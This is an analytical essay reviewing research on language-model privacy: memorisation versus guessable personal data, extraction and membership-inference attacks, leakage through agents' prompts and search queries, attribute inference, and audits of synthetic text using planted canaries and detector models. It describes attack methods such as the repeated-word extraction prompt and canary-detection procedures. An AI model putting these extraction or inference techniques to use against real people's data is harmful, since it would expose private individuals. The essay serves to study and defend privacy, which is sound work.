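Early extraction studies recovered personal information, but it was a small part of the text they extracted. Carlini and colleagues sorted their 604 memorised passages from GPT-2 by hand. Leaving aside news stories, 46 contained people's names, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers or social media handles. Half of those 32 contained the details of businesses, so only about 3% of the passages contained contact details of private individuals.

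Published figures for ChatGPT differ widely. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to output training text. Slashdot reports that this text included whole poems, Bitcoin addresses and personal information, and that 16.9% of the outputs contained personal information. But *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization* (Mireshghallah, 2025) describes the same attack as recovering over 10,000 training examples, "including a dozen PII" (personally identifiable information), or about 0.1%. The first figure is a share of outputs and the second is based on a count of examples, so a single company address could appear in many outputs, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Neither figure separates private people from businesses that want to be contacted.

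### When the prompt gives away the answer

Both studies treated a personal detail as memorised if the model produced it and it was also in the training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that this isn't enough to show memorisation, because the model may be able to infer the detail from the prompt. For example, a model that wasn't trained on Jane Smith's e-mail address can still produce jane.smith@gmail.com when asked for it, and that will sometimes be correct.

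They measure how much of the answer s is already in the prompt p:

cue(s, p) = length of the longest run of characters shared by s and p / length of s

The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an e-mail address, it scores the parts before and after the @ separately, leaves out the ending ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose the address is "janesmith@gmail.com" and the prompt is "The email of Jane Smith is". The prompt contains all nine letters of "janesmith" and four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" contains "mail". The cue is therefore (9 + 4)/14, or 0.93.

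For phone numbers, only digits count towards the cue. If the caller's message introduces the number with "you can reach me on" and contains no other digits, the cue is 0. If the message has just given a fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last digit, the cue is 0.9, and a model that copies the fax number and picks the last digit at random will be right one time in ten. Luo and colleagues then count successes only among prompts whose cue is below a chosen threshold.

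They tested three models trained on a public collection of web text, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. From the training data they took nearly 49,000 records in 32 languages, each with a name, an e-mail address and a phone number. These are the results for the largest model:

| What the model was given | E-mail addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens before the detail in the training data | 1.08% | 0.23% |
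| The person's name, sometimes with their other contact detail | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| A general request for a list of addresses or numbers | 0.29% | 0.28% |

The first two rows give the share of prompts that produced the right answer. The last row appears to give the share of generated addresses or numbers that were real.

These rates are low even before correcting for cues, and most of the successes had strong cues. When the model completed an e-mail address correctly from the preceding text, the average cue was 0.90, compared with 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the cue was below 0.5, the success rate for e-mail addresses was close to zero in every language. Half of the 118 correct phone numbers were French, and Luo and colleagues attribute these successes to nearly identical numbers in the prompt.

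When the prompt contained a name and at most one other detail, 143 of the 172 correct e-mail addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in the usual way. All twelve correct phone numbers were in Russian, and their digits already appeared in the e-mail addresses in the prompts.

The study's most convincing evidence is a comparison with people whose addresses were not in the training data. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 such records, prepared them in the same way and ran the same prompts. At every level of cue, the success rate was almost the same as for the training records, which suggests that training on an address made little difference to whether the model could produce it.

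Membership inference did little better. Luo and colleagues ran eight attacks on text containing e-mail addresses in 25 languages, and the AUCs were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks on the largest model identified between 0.15% and 0.37% of members on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

They conclude that earlier studies overestimated the risk and warn that the mistake can misdirect defences. Some researchers try to remove leaked addresses by editing a model's weights, but if the model only guessed an address, there is no stored copy to remove.

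### How far that result reaches

The study makes a good case against counting guessable addresses as memorised, but it is much weaker evidence that models in general hold little personal information.

There are exceptions even within the study. The largest model correctly completed one English phone number with a cue of 0.20, one Swedish number with a cue of 0.33, and a Belarusian e-mail address with a cue of 0. These are very few among 645 successes, but most of a phone number would be hard to guess, so the model had probably memorised the two numbers. The general requests also produced 2,074 phone numbers that Luo and colleagues count as real. They call this leakage negligible. An attacker would have trouble picking those numbers out of roughly 740,000 candidates, and some may match real numbers by chance, but the low percentage might not reassure people whose numbers are on the list.

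The attack was also mild. Apart from the general requests, Luo and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one attempt, and they stopped after 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses. Chen and Shokri estimate that extraction by greedy decoding leaves around 90% of partly memorised training data unexplored. In their study of diffusion models, Luo, Yu and colleagues point out that tests with a single attempt may not reflect how people use a model.

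The models are small by current standards, and the larger two divide their capacity among 61 languages. Luo and colleagues repeated the test on the Enron e-mails with GPT-J, a mainly English model with six billion weights, which completed 333 addresses. The average cue was 0.77 for the addresses it completed and 0.55 for those it did not. This gap is smaller than in the multilingual models, so cues explain less of the result.

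### Larger models and harder addresses

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, accept the point about cues but reach a very different result. They also used Enron addresses, but first removed every address that followed one of six common patterns, such as firstname.lastname, and then drew 200 from the rest. They also invented 100 employees with addresses that appear nowhere in the e-mails, to measure how often a model would produce a correct address by chance.

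They then trained three models further on 1,052 questions about obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, none of which involved an e-mail address. The training rewarded a model for including the correct answer in its reply. Before and after this training, they asked each model for the 200 addresses, using several wordings and ten attempts, and separately asked it to list any Enron addresses it could.

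| Model (number of weights) | Addresses recalled, before → after | Real addresses listed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 1 → 10 of 200 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 10 → 27 of 200 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 31 → 74 of 200 | 50 → 83 |

The models produced none of the invented employees' addresses. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, so it had not simply become more likely to answer. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the models had memorised the addresses they did produce in pretraining, and that the later training made those addresses easier to retrieve.

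The invented addresses are a weaker control than they seem. They consisted of a fragment of a name and two digits, which is harder to guess than a last name followed by an initial, and some of the 200 real addresses may have followed a pattern of that kind. Zhang and Mireshghallah also report results from the point in training where recall was highest, which makes the increase look larger. And the Enron e-mails are unusually exposed, since researchers have copied and discussed them for two decades. But guesswork alone doesn't easily explain 74 correct addresses, and DeepSeek recalled 31 before the extra training. Luo and colleagues' finding probably doesn't hold for the largest models and widely copied text.

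For the support line, the increase matters more than the totals. If the operator audits the model, finds no leak and then trains it to answer questions better, the audit's result may no longer hold, even if the new training data contains no personal information.

Luo and colleagues also leave out fine-tuning, which is what the operator plans to do. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes the risk there as substantial. It examines personal details that appear only in the inputs used for fine-tuning, not in the text the model learns to produce. If the operator trained a model to write volunteers' replies, for example, the callers' messages would be inputs, and the model might still retain them.

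### Recall through questions

A model can also store a personal fact without being able to recite the sentence it came from. Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies that contained personal details. They then trained the models to follow instructions and tried to extract the details in several ways, including through chat. Models that were better at using what they had learned leaked more, even when they were smaller, but those that recited the biographies better did not necessarily leak more in chat. Some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others.

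If the operator compares two models by how many passages they complete word for word, the model that completes fewer could still reveal more about the callers to a stranger. Someone who wants the phone number may not know the words that precede it, but can easily ask the model for it.

This result separates the recall of facts from the recall of wording, but it doesn't separate leakage from memorisation in the sense used here. The biographies were invented, so apart from a few lucky guesses, a model could give their details only if it had trained on them. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) offers a dataset of web-style documents about fictional events, with questions about those events, so a tester can check separately whether a model has learned the facts and whether it can repeat the text.

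### Memorised but harmless

Most of the text extracted from GPT-2, such as news stories, error logs, software licences and lists of web addresses, raised no privacy concern. Cooper and colleagues give quotations from the United States Constitution as an example of text that a model has plausibly memorised because so many copies exist. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite a 2026 experiment in which models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries recited books by authors whose work was not in the fine-tuning data. This may matter a great deal to those authors, but for reasons of copyright rather than privacy.

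Language models memorise text more easily when it is repeated, but a passage that appears on a thousand web pages is rarely secret. Extraction rates for web text mostly measure text with many copies, so they are a poor guide to privacy.

Repetition in a private archive doesn't mean that information is public, since a caller may leave the same phone number in ten messages without making it public. Ordinary words can also be revealing. "Thanks for last night, the dog and I are both fine" contains no name or number, but if the model reproduced it, the caller's sister might recognise the phrase and learn that the caller had contacted a crisis line.

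### Personal but not memorised

The people outside the training data in the study by Luo and colleagues belong in this group. The model produced their correct addresses without having seen those addresses. The harm was probably small, because anyone who knows a person's name can try the same address without a model. The harm depends on how much a model adds to what its user could have found out alone, and in other situations it can add a lot.

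*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts privacy incidents involving language models into five types. Only one is the reproduction of training data. The others are the exposure of whole conversations by the company that stores them, leaks of information given to the model as input, the inference of personal attributes, and the collection of scattered public facts.

Conversations with a chatbot can be exposed without the model revealing anything. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable after users pressed a button to share them, and that a breach at the company OmniGPT compromised more than 34 million messages. They also describe how conversations can become training data without the user clearly choosing this. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT and Claude users who had opted out of training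 could still opt a conversation back in by clicking a thumbs-up.

A model can leak personal information that it hasn't memorised from training if the information is in its prompt. For example, a user may include a passport number in a prompt so that an agent can book a flight. The agent must use the number for the booking but withhold it from everyone else. In *TRAP*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on tasks with this conflict. All the model families leaked information, and models that followed instructions better tended to leak more. Telling a model to protect the information reduced leakage but made the model worse at the task.

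Moon and colleagues prove that a defence of this type cannot have both a high success rate on the task and a leakage probability of exactly zero. Language models usually calculate probabilities with softmax, a function that never gives any token a probability of exactly 0. An instruction can therefore make the passport number less likely to appear but can't rule it out. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't rely on a prompt such as "never mention callers' names", although zero is a strict standard and a small enough probability might be acceptable.

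An agent can also leak private information through its search queries. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and search the web. In one example, a second model worked out from the agent's search queries alone that a company called Medi Conn had cut its average consultation time by 15%, a figure from the private documents. This was a business secret, but a volunteer who asked an agent to research a caller's illness, town and legal position could expose the caller in the same way.

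### Guessing facts from ordinary writing

People reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A reader familiar with the manoeuvre can guess where the person lives. A language model can make the same inference from information about Melbourne's traffic rules, without any record of the person.

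Staab and colleagues collected comments from real Reddit users and asked language models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. They estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using human readers and took far less time. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the score measures how well the model agreed with careful human readers, who could have been wrong. It also means that people can make the same inferences. But few people would read hundreds of comments to estimate a stranger's income, and a program can do it for every user of a forum. The models in the study date from 2023, and current ones are much more capable.

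Scrubbing doesn't prevent this kind of inference, because there may be no identifier to delete. If the support line's synthetic messages kept the callers' turns of phrase, a reader could use a model to narrow down the callers' ages, regions and occupations. That would be a breach under contextual integrity if the reader should not have that information, and under the legal test if the information could point to one caller.

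A model with web access can also collect facts that are already public. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some websites ask for a pet's name to reset a forgotten password. Mireshghallah and Li also state that such tools can assemble childhood addresses and answers to security questions for less than a dollar per task, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.94. They cite works from 2024 for this, before OpenAI released the tool, so the figure is weak evidence of how well current tools perform.

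Training the model on less personal text would not have prevented any of this, because the cat's name was on the web page when the model accessed it.

### Neither memorised nor personal

Most of what a language model writes about people does not describe any real person. For example, a synthetic corpus might contain an invented message from an invented student called Maya who can't sleep before an exam.

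Such text matters mainly because testers can mistake it for a leak. When Zhang and Mireshghallah asked DeepSeek to list Enron addresses, about 18% of the addresses it gave were not in the e-mails. A scrubber would mark these as personal information too. If the operator scans the synthetic corpus and finds 500 phone numbers, the count alone doesn't show how many callers, if any, the model has exposed. To find out, the operator would have to compare the numbers with the archive. A match on all ten digits is almost certainly a leak, but matching a common first name is no evidence of one.

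### Has research looked in the wrong place?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy research concentrates on too few risks. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% concerned the leakage of training data and 43.6% the exposure of conversations, mostly through work on cryptography and decentralised training. Less than 8% dealt with agents, the inference of personal attributes or the collection of public facts. They call verbatim memorisation of pretraining data "overrated" as a threat, because developers train on huge and varied collections, usually with few passes over the data. They take memorisation during fine-tuning seriously, since it involves smaller datasets and more passes.

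They are right that a good memorisation score is no evidence that a model will avoid most of the incidents they describe. But the count of papers is weaker evidence than it looks that researchers have misallocated their effort. Much of the period it covers came before chatbots and agents were in wide use, so nobody could have studied leaks from them. The field has also changed since then, with many agent benchmarks published in 2026. And the count can't establish misallocation without some estimate of how much harm each type of incident causes.

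Their claim about pretraining is also too strong. They say text that appeared fewer than four times in training has been shown not to pose significant risks, and cite the GPT-2 study. But GPT-2 also reproduced passages that came from a single document. In Mireshghallah's own later experiment with Zhang, large models recalled addresses from pretraining.

One can also reply that memorisation deserves special attention because developers can reduce it. They choose the training data, so they can delete duplicates, scrub phone numbers, add noise and plant canaries to test whether these precautions worked. They can't stop a stranger from pasting someone's public posts into a model, and a model that couldn't draw conclusions from ordinary writing would be of little use. Memorisation is also harder to fix than a security hole in a website, because a company can't recall weights that thousands of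 people have downloaded.

This is a good reason to keep working on memorisation, but not to treat it as a measure of privacy as a whole. Developers can prevent memorisation fairly reliably before training, but they cannot reliably remove it afterwards. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, conclude that verbatim memorisation is so closely tied to a model's general abilities that suppressing it without making the model worse will be very difficult. Measurement is also less reliable than the reply implies, since recall can rise after training on unrelated facts and word-for-word tests can miss what a model reveals in chat. Developers can also measure problems other than memorisation. Moon and colleagues measured leaks from supplied documents, and report that their own approach largely prevented them while keeping the models accurate.

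### What evidence would settle the dispute

A large controlled experiment could resolve most of the technical disagreement. Researchers would invent several thousand people with details that nobody could guess, and write documents about each in varied wording. They would add a random half of the people to the pretraining data of a large current model, some in one document and others in a hundred. They would try to extract the details with prefixes, direct questions and thousands of random samples, and repeat this after every later stage of training. Running the same tests for the people left out would measure how often the model gets such details right by luck.

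If Luo and colleagues are right about models in general, the two halves should score about the same for people who appeared in only a few documents. If the results from DeepSeek are typical, the scores should differ clearly, and the difference should grow with model size and perhaps again after later training.

Resolving the disagreement about priorities requires evidence about how people's information gets exposed. Researchers could recruit volunteers and give one group of attackers a model trained on the volunteers' private messages. A second group would get the same model without that training, but with web search and the volunteers' public posts. Both groups would look for facts the volunteers want kept private, and comparing how many each group got right would show how much memorisation adds to what outsiders can already discover. Regulators could also record how the information got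 out in each breach reported to them.

Whether memorisation and leakage coincide probably depends on the kind of data. For someone who posts under their own name every day, inference and web search may reveal far more than any model has memorised. The callers' messages to the support line are not on the web, so they would mainly leak through a break-in, an indiscreet volunteer, or the models the operator trains and the material it publishes.

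## Whether synthetic text is private because no record was copied

Several recent audits recovered information about source texts from synthetic corpora that contained almost no copied passages. Many people who publish synthetic data conclude that it is safe if it contains no copies. The lack of copies is a sensible reason to publish synthetic text instead of real messages, but the support-line operator could compare every synthetic message with the archive, find no copies and still publish a corpus that reveals information about the people who wrote in.

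### The case for treating new text as safe

A fine-tuned model mostly writes new sentences. In a talk on their audit, Meeus and colleagues showed real film reviews beside synthetic ones. One real line is "very well-written and very well-acted", and a synthetic one is "one of the most enjoyable romantic comedies of the year". Nobody could trace the synthetic line to a particular review, and it probably doesn't come from one, since the model learned how critics praise a comedy from thousands of reviews.

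Synthetic text also has no records that belong to real people. If the operator published the archive with the names removed, each message would still be about a real person, and a reader who recognised that person from one detail would learn everything else in the message. A synthetic message might instead combine one caller's town with another's illness and a family that the model made up.

Finally, the operator keeps the model, so a reader can't prompt it for the phone number. Meeus and colleagues point out that an attacker with the model and the operator's prompt is strictly more powerful than one with only the text, because the first can also generate and study the same kind of text.

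Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung accept that synthetic data can reduce risk in this way, but they object when people treat its synthetic origin as evidence that it is private.

### How publishers make the claim

Documentation for commercial synthetic data tools often treats the absence of copied records as evidence of privacy. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung reviewed seven such tools. MOSTLY AI promises "no one-to-one relation between original and synthetic data". Its two security certificates cover how the company handles data, not what a reader could infer from the output. Syntho cites approval from data experts at the software company SAS and emphasises how useful its data is. Tonic.ai offers differential privacy but leaves it off by default. DataCebo went furthest, with an adjustable ε and tools to measure privacy loss. The review is a rough guide, since its main table lists differential privacy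 as an option at MOSTLY AI but its appendix says the company has none.

Published health data shows a similar range. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) reports a "disclosure risk" of 0.0% for three of its four datasets, based on how far the synthetic patients were from the real ones. It also ran membership and attribute inference attacks. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes synthetic behavioural health data with a differential privacy guarantee. It concludes from a membership test on eight people, at an ε of 10, that the data is robust against such attacks. Eight people are far too few to support that conclusion, though the formal guarantee does not depend on the test.

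*Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev, 2024) reports that census releases in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel satisfy differential privacy, but that such guarantees are still not the norm among researchers and leading vendors.

To see how researchers use the argument, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung searched 18,205 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICML, NeurIPS and ACL, three leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They used keywords for synthetic data, for privacy language such as "GDPR" or "safe to share", and for signs of verification such as "differential privacy" or "membership inference". Among the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, only a small minority combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack.

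A keyword search can't determine whether a paper claims that its synthetic data protects anyone. A paper about a model trained on invented algebra problems would count as making a privacy claim if it mentioned that it used no personal data. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung acknowledge that compulsory ethics statements largely explain why nearly every NeurIPS paper contains privacy language. The search can also overcount formal privacy, because it treats the word "epsilon" as a sign of it, although mathematicians use epsilon for any small quantity. The audit is decent evidence that verification is rare, but not a reliable count of unsupported claims.

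### What a similarity check misses

The usual check is the distance to the closest record, or DCR. For each synthetic record y, a program finds the most similar real record x:

DCR(y) = smallest distance(x, y) over all real records x

The distance might be the share of columns that differ in a table, or the share of words that differ in a text. For text, it might also be the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that people use such measures on the reasoning that a generator that doesn't replicate its training data has learned general patterns, which are supposed to be more private. It adds that they rarely state this reasoning.

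A synthetic record can closely match a real one without leaking private information. For example, a synthetic message that ends with the support line's disclaimer contains an exact copy of real text, but this harms no caller. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) argues that closeness to a real record doesn't mean worse privacy if it would also occur with that record removed. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that two people in a table can have the same values, so an exact match isn't necessarily a leak. It also warns that the absence of exact matches doesn't establish privacy.

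A large distance doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the check looks at synthetic records one at a time, while an attacker can use the whole corpus. Suppose a model would mention dialysis in about 5 of 10,000 synthetic messages if a certain caller's message were left out of its training data, and in about 25 if it were included. None of the 25 has to resemble what the caller wrote. An attacker who knows both rates could conclude that the caller's message was included whenever at least 14 synthetic messages mention dialysis. If mentions occur independently, this rule detects the caller's message more than 99% of the time when it was included, and gives a false alarm less than once in 1,000 times when it wasn't. One message would seldom change the frequency of a single word that much, but an attacker can combine small changes across many words.

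*The DCR Delusion* (2025) compared distance to closest record (DCR) and similar measures with membership inference attacks. It found that these measures are not an adequate substitute for the attacks, although companies and researchers commonly use them as one.

Publishing the result of a similarity check can itself leak private information. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attack on tools that report how many synthetic records exactly match the training data. The attacker requests this count for a synthetic dataset, adds one real person's record to the dataset and requests the count again. If the count rises from zero to one, that person's record was in the training data.

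The main defence of distance measures is that stronger attacks can take too long to run. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company that publishes synthetic versions of billions of records every week. The company couldn't train the many extra generators those attacks need for comparison before each release. The paper instead proposes splitting the real data and using distances to guess which records the generator trained on. This is a better use of distance, because the records left out of training show how close a synthetic record comes to a real one by chance.

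Without such a control, distances can also exaggerate leakage. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) groups synthetic records into clusters and counts a success when a cluster's most central record lies close to any real record. But a generator that learned only general patterns would also produce clusters where real records are common.

### Recognising planted reviews in synthetic text

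Meeus and colleagues tested the argument on text, with an attacker who sees only the synthetic corpus. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They prepared 1,000 canaries and planted about half of them in the training data, with 12 copies of each.
2. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, for one pass over the data. One dataset had 43,296 excerpts from film reviews (SST-2) and the other had 120,000 news articles (AG News).
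3. They generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones, using prompts such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment".
4. They gave the attacker the synthetic texts and asked which canaries had been in the training data.

The synthetic text was realistic enough to be useful. A program trained on synthetic reviews correctly classified 91.5% of reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

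The best attack was remarkably simple. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic corpus, and estimates the probability that the word b follows the word a as

P(b | a) = (count of "a b" + 1) / (count of "a" + V)

where V is the number of different words in the corpus. Adding 1 prevents a pair that never occurs from getting a probability of zero. If V is 5,000 and "custody" occurs 40 times, the probability of "custody hearing" is 1/5,040 if the pair never occurs and 10/5,040 if it occurs nine times. The attack multiplies these probabilities over all the pairs in a canary. It then divides the result by the average from four reference models, which Meeus and colleagues trained in the same way, each with half of the canaries. A high score means that the canary's word pairs are more common in the published text than one would expect.

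They compared this with two similarity attacks, which average the similarity between a canary and the 25 closest synthetic texts, and with an attack by someone who has access to the model. The figures are AUCs. The ordinary canaries are real reviews or articles kept out of the training data, and the strange ones are machine-written texts with a perplexity of about 250.

| Canaries | Access to the model | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
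|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Film reviews, strange | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| News, ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| News, strange | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures for the best attacks on text, 0.71 and 0.66. Either way, the synthetic text revealed some information about which canaries the model had seen, but much less than the model itself did. Looking for similar texts, as a DCR check does, missed most of the information in the word pairs.

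At a false positive rate of 1%, the word-pair attack caught 10.4% of the ordinary canaries in the film reviews and 5.0% of those in the news. An attack with access to the model caught 14.8% and 94.1%. So withholding the model made little difference to how many of the ordinary film-review canaries an attacker could confidently identify.

Copying explains almost none of this. In a further test with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary had been in the training data, and 28.0 when it had not. Runs of eight words from a canary hardly ever appeared in either case, so a search for copied passages would have found almost nothing.

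One partial exception was the canary that the attack identified most confidently. It ended with the website text "Embed from Getty Images" printed twice, and the model repeated that phrase in a synthetic review, but the longest passage they shared was 52 of the canary's 296 characters. Two of the reference models had trained on the same canary, and neither of their outputs contained the phrase. An operator who generates a corpus twice from the same archive may therefore leak different things each time.

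### Why the strangest text leaves few traces

An attacker with access to the model can recognise stranger canaries more easily. A model can predict an ordinary review fairly well without having seen it, but it can give a high probability to a bizarre sentence only if it has memorised it. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, attacks on the model became steadily more successful as the perplexity of the canaries increased.

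As the canaries became stranger, attacks on the text improved at first and then declined to an AUC of about 0.5. A model asked for a positive review starts with words typical of reviews, so it would have to produce the first few words of a bizarre sentence by chance before its memory of the rest made any difference. The model has memorised the sentence but almost never produces it in response to the operator's prompts.

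An operator who tests a synthetic corpus with random strings may therefore miss a leak. Meeus and colleagues suggest canaries that begin like ordinary text and end strangely. With film reviews, an ordinary opening of 30 words raised the AUC from 0.673, for canaries that were strange throughout, to 0.760. With news, the best opening length was 20 words, which raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.716. These gains are modest, and a ten-word opening made the news canaries harder to detect.

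This pattern matters for the support line because real secrets often follow it. The caller who left a phone number probably began with words that many callers use and then gave ten unpredictable digits. The patient's message may also have opened like any other before mentioning a rare illness.

Repeating a record in the training data partly makes up for the attacker's lack of access to the model. The attack on the synthetic text worked about as well with 16 copies of each canary as the attack on the model did with one or two. A record therefore had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be equally exposed through the text.

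### A language model as the detector

Word pairs are a crude way to look for traces, and Mitchell and colleagues used a second language model instead. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with twelve billion weights, on about 465,000 Enron e-mails, then used it to write 100,000 synthetic e-mails, all from the prompt "Write an email thread with 1 message." To make the detector, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Gemma for five passes over the synthetic e-mails. A canary scores high if the detector gives it a much higher probability than the original Gemma does.

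A canary in the training data can make related words and topics slightly more common throughout the synthetic e-mails, even if none of its phrases appear. Fine-tuning the detector on all the e-mails combines these small effects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a link with "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up the other model's preferences even when the text is about something else.

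They planted 3,000 canaries ten times each and held back another 3,000. They had Gemma write many of the canaries at different temperatures, as e-mails from an energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, the canary reads like a normal message about a propane delivery. At 2 it becomes nonsense after a few sentences, and at 3 it is nonsense almost from the start.

The main measure is μ, the distance between two bell curves that an attacker has to tell apart. It is 0 when the attacker can do no better than guess at random, and the highest value this test could give is 7.17.

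| Canaries, ten copies each | μ, word pairs | μ, detector | Caught by the detector at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 0.133 | 1.869 | 17.2% |
| Written at temperature 2 | 0.161 | 2.501 | 32.7% |
| Written at temperature 3 | 0.183 | 2.519 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary opening, strange ending | 0.266 | 2.037 | 17.2% |
| Real e-mails | 0.225 | 1.448 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.200 | 0.609 | 2.4% |

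The detector did far better than the word-pair attack for every kind of canary. The word-pair attack did hardly better than guessing, but the comparison is a little unfair to it because it had no reference models. Mitchell and colleagues left reference models out of both attacks because a real attacker would have only one synthetic corpus.

The values of μ also overstate the detector's strength at most thresholds, because each comes from the threshold where the attack did best. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread and means 2.5 standard deviations apart, the detector would catch 57% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, but the highest figure in the table is 32.7%.

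The paper's pseudocode includes the planted canaries in the detector's training data, which would invalidate the test. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, because the text describes training on the synthetic e-mails alone, and a detector trained on the canaries should have recognised them much more easily than it did.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried to recover unknown text. They gave the detector the first 50 tokens of a canary and had it complete the last ten. To account for lucky guesses, they counted how many more endings it completed for planted canaries than for held-back ones, allowing up to five edits. They describe the gain as significant, and it was largest for canaries generated at a temperature of 0.8, probably because greedy decoding can complete a fairly predictable ending more easily than nonsense. Recovering text is more worrying than membership inference because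 the attacker learns words they didn't already have. But the attacker needs the opening of the real message, and each canary in the experiment had ten copies.

Withholding the model still protected the canaries considerably. An attacker with the fine-tuned model could identify the strangest of the Gemma-written canaries perfectly, whereas the synthetic e-mails never gave a μ above about 2.5. Mitchell and colleagues did not test how this protection changes with the number of synthetic e-mails. In Meeus and colleagues' experiments, the word-pair attack improved as the amount of synthetic text grew, so an operator who publishes a much larger corpus probably loses some of this protection.

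### Matches that would have happened anyway

Canaries can't show whether the details of real people have appeared in a synthetic corpus. An operator could search for these directly, but a match doesn't prove a leak. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, call a match "phantom" if the generator would have been just as likely to produce it without that person's data. They estimate the number of phantoms in three steps:

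1. Assign each person's data at random to a training half or a held-out half, and generate the synthetic corpus from the training half only.
2. List the rare details in both halves, such as phone numbers that belong to only one person.
3. Count how many details from each half appear in the synthetic corpus.

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on about half of a set of financial documents with invented personal details, held out the other half, and generated 100,000 new documents. They found 763 matches with the invented details, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. The held-out matches can't have come from the training data, so they show how many to expect by chance. Since the halves were about equal in size, chance would account for around 271 of the 492 training matches, which leaves about 221 that training explains.

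Phantoms can arise because the model has learned a general pattern, such as a common area code, or because it had already learned the format of phone numbers. If the held-out data was public, it may also have been in the original model's pretraining data. The audit doesn't need to separate these causes, because they should all affect both halves equally.

The counts also give a lower limit on ε. If training made no difference, each match would be equally likely to come from either half. Under differential privacy with δ at 0, the expected share from the training half can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a share s implies that

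ε ≥ ln(s / (1 − s))

The observed share was 492/763, or 64.5%. After allowing for chance, Amin and colleagues put the true share at no less than 59.0%, which gives an ε of at least ln(0.590/0.410), or 0.36. That is a very weak lower bound, given that this model had no formal protection. When they trained with differential privacy at an ε of 10, they found only 26 matches, split 15 to 11, which is consistent with chance.

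The method can also compare texts by meaning, which can detect leakage that a search for copies would miss. Amin and colleagues had another model rewrite comments from the *New York Times* website and told it not to reuse sentences or include personal details. Comparing the most unusual comments with the rewritten ones by meaning gave an AUC of 0.93, while searching for shared runs of 11 to 20 words gave 0.73.

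Similarity in meaning also needs a control before it can count as evidence of leakage. Amin and colleagues present, as an example of leakage, a real and a synthetic record that both describe a childcare worker called Richard Hunt. But the birth dates and parents differ, so the synthetic record could describe an invented person with the same name and job.

On the support line, the method would work well for the phone number but badly for Alice's divorce. If Alice's message were in the training half and Bob's in the held-out half, the divorce would appear in both, so a search for details unique to one person would ignore it. If the operator counted it anyway, a synthetic message that revealed the divorce would match both halves and look partly like a phantom. Even a phantom phone number can lead to unwanted calls for the stranger who has that number.

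### From canaries to callers

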